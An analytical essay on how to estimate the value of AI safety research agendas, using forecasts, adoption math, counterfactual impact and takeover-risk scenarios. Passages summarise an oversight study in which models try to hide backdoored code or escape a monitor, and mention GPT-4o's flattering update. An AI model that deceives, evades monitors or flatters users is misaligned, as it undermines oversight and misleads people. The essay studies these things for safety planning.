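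Funders can now use AI systems for a forecast instead of relying on five strangers. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But p, the agenda's probability of success, is conditional on the threat being real, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among those on which AI forecasters are still unproven. Forecasts on these questions are hard to score because they can't be checked if the condition never comes true.

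Markets seem more useful for small, near-term decisions. *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes how the organisers of MARS, a programme in which mentors lead AI safety research projects, opened a market on each of several proposals in 2025 and planned to choose among them when the markets closed. A researcher quoted in *How to make prediction markets useful for alignment work* wanted questions whose answers would change a plan. For example, the researcher would move to something else if other people were going to work out interpretability anyway. The ARC market fails this test too, since a funder deciding whether to pay for another year would learn very little from knowing that it stood at 26% or 13%.

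### Measuring oversight directly

For some agendas, an evaluator can test how well today's version of the method works. One example is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems, or people with their help, try to supervise stronger ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", then estimated how often the Guard would win against a more capable opponent.

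They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and Houdini's is H, then

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven, or about 9%.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues plotted skill at each game against this rating and fitted lines to the points. They theorize that skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rises linearly, then levels off when there is nothing more to learn. They can use the lines to estimate what happens when Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

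| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers work out by discussion which player is secretly killing them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

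The judge in debate is right 1.7 percentage points more often than a coin toss. Debate looks by far the best of the games, but its judge would be right half the time by chance, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

These estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Guard and Houdini ratings both rise one for one with general ability, and that the Guard has a 400-point advantage when the two are equally capable. Against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each have a 76% chance of success, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three steps the chance falls to 56%, because there are more chances to fail. The multiplication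 assumes that the steps fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real ones may not. If the first model misses a kind of deception, the second may well miss it too.

The 10.0% for code estimates how often an existing method works on one occasion, so it would be wrong to enter it as p. The p of an oversight agenda is the chance that researchers will find a method that works well enough, and they could have an excellent chance of improving on one that now fails nine times in ten. The measured rate is closer to an input to e, since it bears on how much danger remains when a developer uses the method.

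It has weaknesses even as a measure of the method. The Houdinis were ordinary models following instructions to deceive, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The experiments used models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were far behind the best models by late 2026. In the code experiment, stronger models won more often as Houdini, mainly because they were better at writing a backdoor that worked. Once they had a working backdoor, they were no better at hiding it. Their advantage should therefore shrink once nearly every attempt works, and extrapolating the trend to superhuman systems would exaggerate that advantage unless those systems also learn to hide things better.

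A high success rate on one occasion may not be enough to stay in control over many. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the case where oversight happens at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. If each check has a 1% chance of failing and a new system needs checking every month, the chance of still being in control falls to half after 69 months, less than six years.

The approach could still help estimate p if researchers used it to set targets that anyone could check, such as "Get the code inspector from 10% to 90% at a 400-point gap by the end of 2028." Several years of results would show how fast the methods improve compared with the models they have to oversee, which is close to what an evaluator of this agenda needs to know.

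### Deadlines and the forecasters who missed them

The p in the formula also depends on when the research has to be ready, and forecasters have recently misjudged the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

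| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an unsolved maths problem such as a Millennium Prize problem around 2054 (median) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
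| Most forecasters: AI can handle 3-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on the LiveCodeBench Pro coding benchmark by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

Todd expected faster progress than most people did on both benchmarks. He blames part of his error on doubting that the speedup that began in 2024 would last. *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought extreme, was much more accurate, and events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At that pace, something it placed three years away would take 3.3 to 4.3 years.

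These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them have the same cause, a trend that continued when people expected it to slow down. They are closer to one observation than to five. People who always predict fast progress will look accurate in any period when progress is fast, and company leaders have reasons to predict it whether or not it is coming. Forecasters were also mostly right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP and employment. Capability forecasts are the relevant ones for Christiano's deadline, which is the arrival of broadly superhuman AI, but an agenda that has to be ready before AI runs much of the economy may have longer.

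All the same, an evaluator who took a deadline from a survey of experts in 2024 should probably bring it forward. How much this lowers p depends on whether AI also speeds up the research. Suppose an agenda has a 5% chance of succeeding in each year of work at today's pace, if it hasn't succeeded already:

| Years until the deadline | p at today's pace | p if AI doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 64% |
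| 5 | 23% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |

Moving the deadline from ten years to five cuts p from 40% to 23%, and doubling the pace of research restores it. With a two-year deadline, the research would have to go five times as fast to keep p at 40%. A mostly mathematical agenda is more likely to reach that pace than it was in 2024, given what AI has since done in mathematics. But some parts of ARC's plan, such as the work on real-world data and on deciding what behaviour to train a model towards, may not speed up as much.

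## Adoption, effect on risk and possible harm

A method that works and is ready in time doesn't reduce risk until developers use it. Estimators usually enter adoption, a, and the effect on the addressed risk, e, as fractions between 0 and 1, which assumes that an agenda can't increase risk. But safety research could make a catastrophe more likely, and the estimate can then be negative.

### When a single holdout matters

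Suppose five developers are building dangerous AI systems, and each independently has an 80% chance of adopting a safety method that works perfectly. On average, four of the five, or 80%, adopt it. The chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The right value of a can be 80% or 33%, depending on how dangerous a developer is without the method.

Let q be the chance that a developer without the method causes a catastrophe. If none of the five developers adopts it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − q)⁵. If each developer has an 80% chance of adopting it, each causes a catastrophe with probability 0.2q, and the chance of at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.2q)⁵. The effective value of a is the fraction by which this chance falls.

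| Danger from each developer without the method, q | Risk if nobody adopts | Risk at 80% adoption | Effective a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 80% |
| 10% | 41% | 9.6% | 77% |
| 50% | 97% | 41% | 58% |
| 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% |

When q is small, two developers will rarely both cause a catastrophe, so each adopter removes roughly its own share of the risk, and average coverage is a good approximation for a. If q is 100%, a single developer that doesn't adopt is enough to cause a catastrophe, so only the probability that all five adopt matters. Someone who thinks q is high should therefore use a lower a than someone who thinks it is low, even if they agree completely about adoption. This is an exception to the rule that people with different baselines can agree on the relative reduction.

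Real developers copy each other and answer to some of the same regulators, so their decisions aren't independent. If there is an 80% chance that a law makes all five adopt the method, and otherwise none of them do, a is 80% in every row.

Developers also differ in how dangerous they are. If the leading developer accounts for 60% of the risk and has a 90% chance of adopting, while four others account for 10% each and have a 30% chance, weighting by risk gives a = 66%. The simple average is 42%, which is too low. The simple average can also be too high, and I suspect it often is, because a developer that ignores safety research is probably more dangerous than average.

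### What it costs to use a method

The alignment tax is the extra money, time or lost usefulness that a developer accepts to make a system safe. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a strategy for a responsible developer that leads its competitors by 1–12 months. If that developer finds a way to align very capable systems with a low tax, it can share the method and competitors will use it. If the tax is high, competitors who are racing hard will reject the method, and their systems will probably go rogue. Competitors will also overtake the leader if it accepts too high a tax itself.

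A developer's lead therefore limits how much delay it will accept. Suppose every lead between 1 and 12 months is equally likely, and developers adopt any method that delays them by less than their lead. They will adopt a method that delays them by three months 82% of the time, and one that delays them by six months 55% of the time. If two agendas each produce a three-month method, the chance of adoption can't be 82% for both, because adopting both would delay a developer by six months. An evaluator who looks at one agenda at a time will easily miss this.

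A less effective method can remove more risk if it is easier to adopt. A method with adoption a = 0.2 and effectiveness e = 0.5 removes 10% of the risk it addresses, while an easier one with a = 0.8 and e = 0.2 removes 16%.

Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological weapons show how reducing a safety method's drawbacks can get it into a product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained separate models to screen users' requests and the main model's answers. An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to get around it but refused too many harmless requests. A lighter version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic began using filters of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its monitors that turn a model's internal activity into text also moved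 from research to production, in 2026.

In both cases a developer adopted its own employees' work, which is about the easiest kind of adoption. Neither case is much evidence of whether a competitor would accept the same drawbacks. The filters address misuse, and a developer may accept drawbacks more readily to protect against terrorists than to protect against a model that seems to behave well.

Developers don't always adopt a safety measure, even when it costs little. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its standard tests and trials with users looked good. OpenAI had no test for flattery among those it used to approve releases, and its research on emotional reliance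 had not yet become part of that process. A flattery test costs very little compared with training a model, and OpenAI had the researchers and the money to run one.

### From a laboratory result to e

A method's success rate in experiments is only one input to e. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of dangerous actions in experiments, and a developer responds in time to 60% of its alarms. Without other safeguards, the monitor would prevent 48% of the catastrophes it was meant to prevent.

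But developers already have other safeguards, which tend to catch the same easy cases as the monitor. If the monitor catches only 30% of the dangerous actions that get past those safeguards, e is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. An evaluator who took e straight from the experiment would enter 0.8, more than four times the correct value.

The 60% depends on the developer's willingness to act on an alarm. Doing so might mean taking a profitable model off the market for months, and a company in a close race may decide that the alarm was false. So the developer's effort affects e as well as a.

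### Greenblatt's five levels of effort

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, described plans for four levels of political will and a Plan E for situations with almost none. He estimated the probability of each situation and the probability of AI takeover within it.

| Plan | Situation | Chance of the situation | Takeover risk in it |
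|---|---|---|---|
| A | A strong international agreement allows a long slowdown, of perhaps ten years, and huge investment in safety | 5% | 7% |
| B | The US government helps American developers gain 1–3 years for safety work | 10% | 13% |
| C | The leading developer is willing to spend much of a lead of 2–9 months on safety | 25% | 20% |
| D | The leading developer doesn't take the risk very seriously, but 10–30 employees do, and they get about 3% of its computing power | 45% | 45% |
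| E | The leading developer makes almost no effort | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a total takeover risk of about 38%, of which Plans D and E account for 31.5 percentage points. A method that only a patient developer would use can therefore address at most the 6.7 points in Plans A to C. Halving the risk there would remove 3.3 points. A method that the handful of employees in Plan D could carry out would achieve the same reduction by removing a sixth of the risk there.

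On these numbers, takeover risk is 75% with almost no effort and 45% with only a few dozen people and 3% of the computing power, a relative reduction of 40%. Technical work shouldn't get all the credit, because a company that employs nobody to worry about takeover is probably careless in other ways too. Even if technical work explains only half the difference, it reduces the risk by a fifth.

Political will looks at least as valuable. If half of the Plan D situations became Plan C situations, total risk would fall by 5.6 points. A technical advance would have to remove more than a quarter of the risk in Plan D to match that.

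The 20% for Plan C may be too low. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* is about a Plan C developer with a slightly wider range of leads, and calls misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of following its plan. The roadmap it summarises is a rough draft, and the most likely outcome can have a probability below 50%. But if the risk in Plan C is 50%, halving the risk in Plans A to C removes 7.1 percentage points instead of 3.3, so expensive methods are worth about twice as much.

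### The default settings in Rethink Priorities' model

Nothing so far allows for research that makes things worse. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* argues that anyone comparing agendas should add a factor for uncertainty about the sign of their impact. A commenter there pointed to a model that already has one. The research group Rethink Priorities released it in 2023 to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. As the commenter quotes them, the default settings for a huge project on AI misalignment are:

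- a 97.3% chance of no effect
- if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad
- a bad effect that raises the risk by 30% as much as a good effect would lower it

The last setting is easy to misread as a 30% increase in the total risk, which would usually be far larger.

These settings broadly match the model's documentation. Rethink Priorities explains that a project randomly helps, does nothing or backfires in each simulation, and that the default chance of backfiring is "nontrivial" for AI projects. In the discussion below the announcement, a user complained that more than $8 billion bought only a 3% chance of success. That matches the 2.7% chance of having an effect, rounded up, but that figure includes bad effects as well as good ones. The chance of a good effect is 0.027 × 0.7, or 1.9%, and the chance of a bad one is 0.8%.

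Let G be the reduction in risk when the project goes well. The net value is then

0.027 × (0.7 × G − 0.3 × 0.3 × G) = 0.027 × 0.61 × G ≈ 0.0165 × G

Without the possible harm it would be 0.0189 × G, so backfiring takes away 13% of the value. The 97.3% makes the whole estimate smaller but can't change its sign. That depends on the other two settings:

| Chance that an effect is good | Harm as a multiple of the benefit | Net value if there is an effect |
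|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.61 G |
| 70% | 1 | 0.40 G |
| 55% | 0.3 | 0.42 G |
| 55% | 1 | 0.10 G |
| 55% | 2 | −0.35 G |

If a project has a 70% chance of reducing risk and a 30% chance of increasing it, the increase would have to be more than about 2.3 times as large as the reduction for the project to do more harm than good in expectation. If the chances are 55% and 45%, the threshold falls to about 1.2 times.

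Another comment in the discussion estimated that the project would reduce existential risk over the next century by about 0.6% overall. This is presumably a relative figure, because the model measures effects as proportional reductions. In that case G is 0.6% / 0.0165, or about 36%, which means the project removes more than a third of the risk when it works. That is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that even a billion-dollar megaproject was unlikely to remove a significant portion of any threat. The statement makes more sense if it describes the average over all outcomes, since 0.6% is small.

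The team struggled to agree on the defaults and advised users to put "very little trust" in them. They justified the low chance of an effect by arguing that alignment might be too hard for money to solve, or easy enough not to need the money, and that getting developers to adopt a solution looked "extremely daunting". They also thought the chance of having an impact should plausibly be somewhat higher, and the chance that the impact is good somewhat lower, because a few billion dollars would "shake things up" either way.

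That revision could raise or lower the net value. Suppose the chance of an effect doubles to 5.4% but only 55% of effects are good. The net value then rises from 0.0165 G to 0.0224 G if harms are 0.3 times as large as benefits, but falls from 0.0108 G to 0.0054 G if harms are as large as benefits.

The commenter who quoted the defaults thought the main lesson was the importance of reducing uncertainty about the sign. The table gives an idea of how much that could be worth. With a 55% chance that an effect is good and harms as large as benefits, someone who could spot the bad cases beforehand and cancel them would raise the value from 0.10 G to 0.55 G. (A donor can also choose to give harms extra weight, which Rethink Priorities allows in its 2026 model, but that changes how the donor values the outcomes and leaves their probabilities alone.)

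### Harm doesn't have to pass through every factor

In the Rethink Priorities settings, harm is a fraction of the benefit, which can greatly understate the harm from a research agenda. The benefit arrives only if the research succeeds in time and developers use it. An agenda that fails to produce a safety method can still lead to a published idea that makes AI more capable.

Take the invented agenda from the first worked example, which lowers a 20% risk by 0.1 percentage points, and add a chance that it raises the risk by one point:

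| Chance of raising the risk by one point | Net change in risk |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.10 points |
| 2% | −0.08 points |
| 5% | −0.05 points |
| 10% | none |
| 20% | +0.10 points |

A 10% chance of harm cancels out the benefit of an agenda that looked worth 1,000 microdooms. But the counterfactual factor applies to harms too, since another laboratory might soon have published the same idea.

In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk about Rethink Priorities' work, Clatterbuck (2024) argues that the chance of backfiring matters most for projects with small expected gains. This is true when the harm has a fixed size. An expected harm of 100 microdooms cancels a tenth of the gain from a project worth 1,000 microdooms and all of the gain from one worth 100. If harm is proportional to benefit, as in the model's defaults, both projects lose the same fraction of their value.

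### Faster AI and false confidence

The most familiar way for safety research to do harm is by speeding up AI development. Training models on people's ratings made them better at following instructions, and so much more useful as products. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* mentions similar worries about interpretability, since someone who understands how a network works may see how to build a better one.

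Faster progress leaves every other agenda less time. For an agenda with a 5% chance of success per year and five years left, bringing the deadline forward by a tenth of a year, about five weeks, lowers p from 22.6% to 22.2%. If its other factors match those of the agenda in the table, it loses about 40 microdooms. Across 25 such agendas, the loss is roughly 1,000 microdooms, as much as the agenda in the table gains. A five-week delay would gain about as much, so research that persuades developers to wait can be valuable even if it solves no alignment problem.

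False confidence does harm even if it doesn't make AI more capable. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes* acknowledges that good plans might give people "an excuse" to call for full speed ahead, which would be disastrous if the plans didn't work well enough. Its author still thought the risk was worth taking to be honest about the plans and their potential.

A test for dangerous models can increase risk if it makes developers less cautious. Imagine 100 futures, in 20 of which a developer has built a model that will cause a catastrophe if released. Without a test, the developer is nervous and holds back half of its models, so there are 10 catastrophes. With a test, it releases every model that passes. A test that catches 60% of dangerous models lets 8 through, so it helps, but one that catches 40% lets 12 through, so it does harm. The weaker test would also reduce risk if the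 developer stayed as cautious as before.

Clatterbuck tentatively puts AI governance and evaluations among the kinds of work least likely to backfire. That seems right for evaluations that find problems. An evaluation that models mostly pass is more likely to backfire, especially if the developer chooses what to do with the result.

### The doomed rock climber

Safety work could also do harm by preventing small accidents that would have made people more careful. Control research is an obvious candidate because it aims to stop early AI escapes that might alarm governments. Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about how much of the risk control research addresses.

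Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, take a related thought much further. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so a friend who hands it over turns a few broken bones into a death. They argue that AI safety measures may be like the chalk, on four premises:

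- AI will certainly fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse things will be.
- Safety measures make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four hold, people shouldn't provide safety measures. Cappelen and his co-authors present this as a puzzle in which seemingly sound reasoning leads to a highly implausible conclusion. They don't extend the reasoning to measures like sterilising surgical instruments, which doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

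An optimist can deny that failure is certain. Making disasters less frequent only postpones the first one, so safety has to improve faster than the danger grows. For example, if the first generation of powerful AI has a 10% chance of failing, and each later generation has half the chance of the one before, the chance that at least one generation ever fails is only about 19%.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such progress can continue. Safety depends on fallible programmers and regulators, which limits how reliable it can get. Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last because it requires more precision, whereas causing damage requires none. If people use AI to improve safety, the balance between protection and danger will fluctuate, and one bad period could be enough to cause a failure. These are good reasons to expect some risk in every generation, but they don't make failure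 certain. If the chance of failure stays at 1% per generation, the chance of a failure within 20 generations is 18%. It approaches 100% only if people go on building riskier systems for hundreds of generations.

Another reply is to reduce the damage from failures, as a net under the climber would. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures face the same human limits and that some damage, such as deaths, can't be undone. They add that these measures may spread out the timing of failures, which raises the average damage if damage grows fast enough. If it doubles every year, a failure in year five does 32 units of damage, while one that is equally likely in year four or year six does 40 on average. But they accept that some measures both prevent failures and soften them, like handles fixed to the rock. These could be a great idea even if the climber gets higher. Many real safety measures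 seem closer to handles than to chalk. For example, a monitor that can shut down a misbehaving model makes a failure less likely and also limits how far it goes.

In my view, the most damaging reply is that making the first disaster worse can still reduce the total harm. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first attack much worse, because the first attack is now on the town, but you should obviously save it anyway. Likewise, letting a small AI failure happen achieves nothing if the large one happens regardless.

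Cappelen and colleagues respond that nobody can be sure the large one will come regardless, because destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also suggest that AI that seems safe would attract more funding and bring the final disaster forward. Both are possible, and they agree that the overall effect then needs careful weighing. But the argument then rests on small accidents making people cautious and on safety speeding up development, and an evaluator can quantify both.

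Suppose a safety measure directly lowers takeover risk by 0.2 percentage points. It also has a 5% chance of preventing an accident that would have alarmed governments enough to cut the risk from 20% to 16%. Possibly preventing that accident raises expected risk by 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 points, which cancels the direct benefit. If the chance of preventing the accident is only 1%, the measure still lowers risk by 0.16 points overall.

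The 4 points are the hardest part to estimate. After the flattery incident, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process, so even a minor accident can change what a developer does. But the change was narrow and aimed at the behaviour that had just embarrassed the company. To remove a fifth of all takeover risk, an accident would have to make developers or governments cautious about dangers they hadn't yet seen.

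## What additional research changes

Even if developers use an agenda's method and it prevents a catastrophe, the agenda deserves little credit if another team was about to publish the same thing. The counterfactual factor, c, corrects for this, so it depends on whether anyone else would have done the work and how much later. Someone considering joining an agenda needs to estimate the benefit of adding one researcher instead, which is usually much smaller than the agenda's total benefit divided by its staff.

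### Whether someone else would do the work

Companies have their own reasons to do some alignment research. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI risk, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If its maker rewards it only for removing dust, it may throw away dusty valuables or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its maker has to work out how to give it better goals before selling it. This makes c low for research of that kind. It is higher for research on flaws that appear only in very capable systems, because a hidden flaw doesn't stop a product from selling. Shlegeris has argued that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people working on something else won't help much with some of its core problems.

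*When is AI safety research harmful* argues that highly theoretical safety research plausibly wouldn't happen otherwise, while empirical research has a smaller counterfactual impact. This favours an agenda like ARC's, since few other groups want to do its mathematics. But researchers may neglect a theory because they think it won't work, and if they are right, the agenda has a low p as well as a high c.

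For a single job, c also depends on what happens to the runner-up. If the runner-up would have been 80% as productive and leaves the field, the person who gets the job adds 20% of a researcher. If the runner-up takes another safety job, and the person displaced from that job does the same, the chain may end with somebody filling a post that would have stayed empty. The field then gains almost a whole researcher. Nobody has good data on how often each outcome happens. The 30% used for the equivalent of c in a career calculator from April 2026 is a judgement call.

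An evaluator should also check that p doesn't already account for other people's work. Dewey's 10% for HRAD, for example, would have been 20% without other alignment research.

### What it is worth to be early

If one team doesn't do a piece of research, somebody usually does it later, as Cotton-Barratt points out in his work on research funding. In his nuclear fusion example, the world spends $5 billion on fusion in the year it succeeds, so an extra dollar brings success forward by a five-billionth of a year. If fusion's benefit is $1 trillion a year, that much time is worth $200. After allowing for the chance of failure and for growth in spending before success, he estimates a benefit of about $22 per dollar.

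Developing a method to prevent an AI takeover sooner helps only if it would otherwise come too late, whereas developing fusion sooner always helps because fusion is useful every year. If the method is ready in 2030 instead of 2031 and the first system that needs it arrives in 2035, the extra year gains nothing. If the system arrives between those two dates, the method is ready in time only because of the extra year. The value of a speed-up is therefore the probability that the last moment when the method can still work falls within the time gained.

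Let h be the chance that the deciding moment comes in any given year, if it hasn't come already, and let t be the number of years gained. Then

c = 1 − (1 − h)^t

With h = 20%, gaining six months gives 1 − 0.8^0.5, or about 11%.

| How much later the work would otherwise arrive | c if h = 5% | c if h = 20% | c if h = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| 6 months | 2.5% | 11% | 29% |
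| 2 years | 10% | 36% | 75% |
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The bottom row often matters most. If there is a 70% chance that another team would produce the method six months later and a 30% chance that nobody would, c is 0.7 × 0.106 + 0.3 × 1, or 37%. Four-fifths of that comes from the 30% chance that nobody else would produce it.

These values assume that the deciding moment hasn't come before the team finishes, because p already accounts for that possibility. Suppose a team will finish in 3.5 years and its competitors in 4. With h = 20%, there is a 46% chance that the deciding moment comes after the team finishes, and a 4.8% chance that it comes in the six months between the team finishing and its competitors finishing. Dividing 4.8 by 46 gives the 10.6% for c. An evaluator who entered 4.8% for c and also reduced p for the deadline would count the deadline twice.

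A funder should care about the 4.8%, which doesn't always rise as timelines get shorter. It would be 2.1% with h = 5% and 2.6% with h = 50%. Six months rarely matters if the deciding moment is probably far away, and both teams will be too late if it is probably very close.

Cotton-Barratt's calculation assumes that other funders don't react to the extra spending. He notes that they might give more, because a promising result can attract money to a problem, or give less, because a problem that already has plenty of money may look like a worse use of the next dollar.

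### Jurkovic's three models

In 2023 Nikola Jurkovic published three models of what one more person adds to the AI safety field, with a warning that they were "extremely naive and simple". The first assumes that every doubling of the workforce removes the same amount of risk. It starts from a workforce of 350 and an ideal size of 100,000, at which the field would have removed 20 percentage points of risk. The value of one more person is then

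0.2 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) = 0.0000496

or about 49 microdooms, as Jurkovic gives it.

Dividing by ln(100,000) spreads the 20 points over all the growth from one person to 100,000. On a logarithmic scale, a workforce of 350 is already halfway there, so under this model the field has removed 10.2 points and has 9.8 to go. But a user may well mean that all 20 points are still to come, for example if they think the risk is 30% today and a full-sized field could bring it down to 10%. The 20 points are then spread over the growth from 350 to 100,000, so the denominator becomes ln(100,000/350) and the answer doubles to 101 microdooms.

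The size of the workforce matters even more. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical safety work in 2025, and another 500 did non-technical work such as policy. A commenter noticed that the author had always revised past years' estimates upward, and suggested that the true 2025 figure might also be 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers.

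| Current workforce | Microdooms per extra person, if the 20 points include past progress | If all 20 points are still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 50 | 101 |
| 600 | 29 | 65 |
| 1,200 | 14 | 38 |
| 2,000 | 9 | 26 |

In a linear model, Jurkovic assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with every person contributing equally. Each of the 9,650 newcomers would then avert about 10 microdooms.

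The third model lets impact vary between people. It assumes that the existing 350 people have together reduced catastrophic risk by 10 percentage points, and that 10% of them account for 90% of the impact (a Pareto distribution). The median person averts 31 microdooms and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, above even the 90th percentile, because a few people contribute so much.

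The Pareto model's 286 microdooms and the logarithmic model's 49 differ mostly because the first is an average and the second is a marginal value. The two models nearly agree on the average. In the logarithmic model, the existing 350 people have removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, an average of 291 microdooms each. The next person adds only 49 because the easier gains have already been made. Someone deciding whether to join the field should use the marginal figure. A commenter wondered why the Pareto results didn't depend on the field's ideal size. The reason is that those results divide up what existing researchers have already achieved, while the ideal size affects only what remains.

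Jurkovic concluded that all three models gave at least one microdoom per extra professional. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they all assume that safety work removes 10 or 20 percentage points of risk. If an ideal field would remove only 0.4 percentage points, the logarithmic model gives one microdoom per extra professional.

Average and marginal value also differ within an agenda. Christiano's estimate for ARC comes to 4,000 microdooms, and the post invites researchers to apply. Suppose ARC has 20 researchers, for an average of 200 microdooms each, and doubling the staff would raise p from 10% to 12%. One more researcher is 7% of a doubling on a log scale and would raise p by 0.14 percentage points. If the rest of ARC's benefit grows in proportion, that is worth 56 microdooms, well below the average of 200. The job may still be an excellent one for an applicant.

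### Why estimators count in doublings

Dividing a field's total impact by its headcount assumes that the thousandth researcher adds as much as the first. A field of 500 people would probably have much more than half as good a chance of averting a catastrophe as a field of 1,000, since people tend to start with the most promising work. One remedy is to spread the probability of success over doublings of total effort, for example by assuming that each doubling lowers risk by 5–10% in relative terms. If the baseline risk is 20%, a doubling that lowers it by 5% removes one percentage point.

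Cotton-Barratt's rule for problems of unknown difficulty, that each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, is a reason to count in doublings even if people don't choose the best work first. Let x be the least effort that might be enough and y the most. The chance of success by the time people have spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and the next unit of effort adds about 1 / (z × ln(y/x)). For a problem that might take 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, the year after the hundredth has a 0.14% chance of being the one that solves it.

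That estimate applies before anyone starts. If people have worked on the problem for 100 years without solving it, it must take longer than that, so the remaining range is 100 to 10,000 years. The chance of solving it in the next year rises to 1 / (100 × ln(100)), or 0.22%. Failure so far is therefore no reason to give up on such a problem, though success in the next year is still much less likely than it was in the first year of the range, when the chance was 1.4%.

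The range for alignment could be very wide. The discussion of the field's growth includes a comparison between the Apollo programme, which employed about 400,000 people, and Newton, who found the law of gravitation alone. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* puts Apollo's cost at roughly $200 billion in today's money and argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify a dramatic increase in funding. With a range that wide, even a large error in y makes little difference. Raising the ideal size in Jurkovic's formula from 100,000 to 10 million lowers the answer only from 50 to 35 microdooms.

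The rule fails when people know something about the difficulty. If a solution needs 1,000 years of routine work as well as an unknown insight, the first 999 years can't produce a solution. The problem may also be impossible, so the chances of success have to add up to less than 100%. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) also models someone who divides a fixed amount of effort among approaches of unknown quality. Effort leads to success only on a good approach, so a long failure could mean that the problem is hard or that the approach is bad. An extra researcher might then do more good by starting a new approach than by joining an old one.

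Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should also be roughly logarithmic for a whole field, which works on many problems at once. If each tenfold range of difficulty contains about the same number of problems, and hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones, each doubling of effort solves problems of about the same total value. He tested this on 100 invented problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last, with researchers working on all of them in parallel. Doubling the total effort from 1,000 units to 2,000 should have halved the value of the next unit, but that value fell only by a factor of 1.4, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

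His argument also requires that no single discovery be much more valuable than all the others, which may not be true of alignment. If only one breakthrough would prevent a takeover, nearly all the benefit will come from one doubling. The logarithmic rule can still describe expected value if nobody knows which doubling that is. It doesn't fit if one is confident that alignment needs a hundred times today's talent, because the next six doublings would then add very little.

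Returns can also diminish more slowly than a logarithmic curve implies. Open Philanthropy tends to treat the returns on its grants as logarithmic by default, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns with a gentler curve, on which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 / (total spending)^0.375. On that curve, growth from 350 researchers to 2,000 would divide the value of an extra researcher by 1.9, compared with 5.7 on a logarithmic curve.

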